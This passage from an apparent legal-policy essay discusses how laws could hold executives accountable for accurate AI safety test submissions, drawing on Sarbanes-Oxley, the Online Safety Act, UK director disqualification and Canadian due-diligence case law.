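A certificate could be more effective if it covered what the signer had personally done. Suppose the law required her to certify that she had compared the number of runs in the test software's log with the number in the submission. If she made the comparison, she would probably find the missing run, unless the testers had also tampered with the log. If she signed without making it, she would know that her statement was false, and prosecutors would not have to prove that she knew about the run.

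A certification law also needs a penalty for refusing to sign. Section 906 sets a punishment for filing a false certificate but does not expressly set one for failing to file. Biden (2003), in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, put on record a Justice Department letter stating that prosecutors could use other criminal provisions against executives who failed to file. An AI law could treat an unsigned submission as if it had not been filed.

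### Fines and bans without a conviction

A regulator can fine a company for a false answer without accusing anyone of a crime. Ofcom's *How to comply with the Online Safety Act* (2024) warns that an inaccurate or incomplete response can count as a failure to comply. It cites two fines imposed under older rules for video platforms: £1.05 million on the provider of OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, for inaccurate information about its age checks, and £1.875 million on TikTok for inaccurate data on safety controls. The OnlyFans provider had told Ofcom that its software challenged anyone who looked younger than 23, but the actual setting was 20, a fact that a company can check before it answers.

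Under a civil rule like Ofcom's, the AI developer would probably pay a penalty for the missing run, no matter who had hidden it. The American state AI laws excuse statements that were honest and reasonable, so the developer's liability under them might depend on whether the testers' dishonesty counts as the company's. The head of safety would not have to pay anything herself in either case.

Collecting fines can be difficult. Griffiths (2026) reports in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and the £135,000 they paid was less than 2% of the total. Most of the early targets were small services based abroad, and Griffiths expects that larger firms are more likely to pay. A leading AI developer with offices and customers in the country imposing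 a fine would find it much harder to ignore.

Disqualification instead targets the individual. Under section 9A of the UK's Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court can ban a director for up to 15 years if the company broke competition law and the director's conduct makes them unfit to manage a company. The court may take into account that the director ought to have known of the breach, so a ban does not require proof that they actually knew. The first case ended in December 2016, when Daniel Aston, the managing director of an online poster seller that had fixed prices, accepted a five-year ban.

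One hidden run would be weak evidence that the head of safety was unfit, because she had a review and could easily fix it. If runs went missing from three submissions in two years and she never changed the process, a regulator would have a good case for a ban without showing that she knew about any of them. Unlike the Purdue Frederick exclusions, the ban would depend on her fitness for the job, but it could harm her just as much.

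### Protection for prompt correction

Under *Park*, an officer who rechecks an old submission may uncover her own crime. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it contains a material error. If it does, a recheck would have a 90% chance of finding the error, and outsiders would have a 20% chance. If every error that becomes public leads to a conviction, her risk of conviction is 2% if she leaves the submission alone and about 9% if she rechecks it and publishes what she finds. If the law protects officers who report their own errors, rechecking cuts the risk to 0.2%.

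Under the Online Safety Act, a company that failed to answer a notice in time has a defence if it shows that complying was not reasonably practicable at the time and that it has since taken all reasonable steps to comply. Once there is enough evidence to raise this defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A company that knowingly or recklessly gave false information has no defence merely because it later corrected it.

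Canada once required advertisers who relied on due diligence to show both that they had taken care and that they had promptly corrected the misleading claim. In *Wholesale Travel*, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the correction requirement because advertisers who had not been negligent could be convicted under it. This suggests that an AI law should make correction an additional way to avoid conviction, even for an officer who cannot prove that she took reasonable care.

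The protection would need limits, because a developer could publish a flattering submission before a launch and correct it once customers had signed up. It should exclude anyone who knew of the error when signing, and require the correction within a fixed time of discovery and before an outsider raises the problem. The company could still face a civil fine, since a regulator may have relied on the false version. Even under a strict rule, the head of safety would be protected if she found the missing run in June and published it that week, but not if a journalist had raised it first.

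### Naming the responsible officer

The other addition is a duty to name the responsible officer before anything goes wrong. The officer would have fair warning and a reason to ask questions before signing, and prosecutors would avoid much of the argument about authority that dominates Park trials. Without this duty, companies might not name anyone. techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post OSA assessment of the tech sector* reports that Ofcom's first assessment of the industry under the Online Safety Act found many providers had not named a senior person responsible for their risk assessments.

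The main objection is that companies will choose scapegoats. Parliament normally defines who can be guilty of a crime and prosecutors decide whom to charge, but Sibson pointed out that the Online Safety Bill let the company under investigation choose who could be prosecuted. She imagined companies promoting "an expendable someone" for the purpose. The person they chose had no right to object, and might resign or call a lawyer instead of improving the company's answers. A very large company might truthfully reply that no single manager could ensure compliance.

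The final Online Safety Act reduces some of these dangers. Managers charged over false information have a defence if they were not senior managers when the offence took place, or did not know they had been named. Section 202 also makes officers guilty if their consent, connivance or neglect led to the company's offence, whether or not the company named them. Sibson thought a clause of this kind was enough without the naming rule. Such a clause stops a company from confining the risk to one person, but it gives nobody advance notice that they are responsible for checking a particular submission.

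In 2019, the British government recognised that it would be hard to prescribe which roles should carry liability (Global Partners Digital, 2023). Letting the company choose avoids that difficulty, but the company can then choose someone junior as a scapegoat. Sarbanes-Oxley prevents this more simply by naming the chief executive and chief financial officer in the statute.

Requiring signatures can also produce a lot of useless paperwork. An executive who has to sign will often ask the people below them to sign first, who will ask the people below them in turn. The head of safety could collect a form from every tester stating that the submission was complete, and the testers who had hidden the run would sign it too. A due-diligence defence makes this worse, because a thick file of forms looks like evidence of care. The remedy is to make each form record a check instead of an assurance. For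 example, a reviewer who has to write down how many runs the software logged would usually have to open the log to answer honestly.

For an AI safety submission, the statute could require both the chief executive and the head of safety to sign. The head of safety may understand the tests better, but the chief executive can delay a launch while someone looks for a missing test run.
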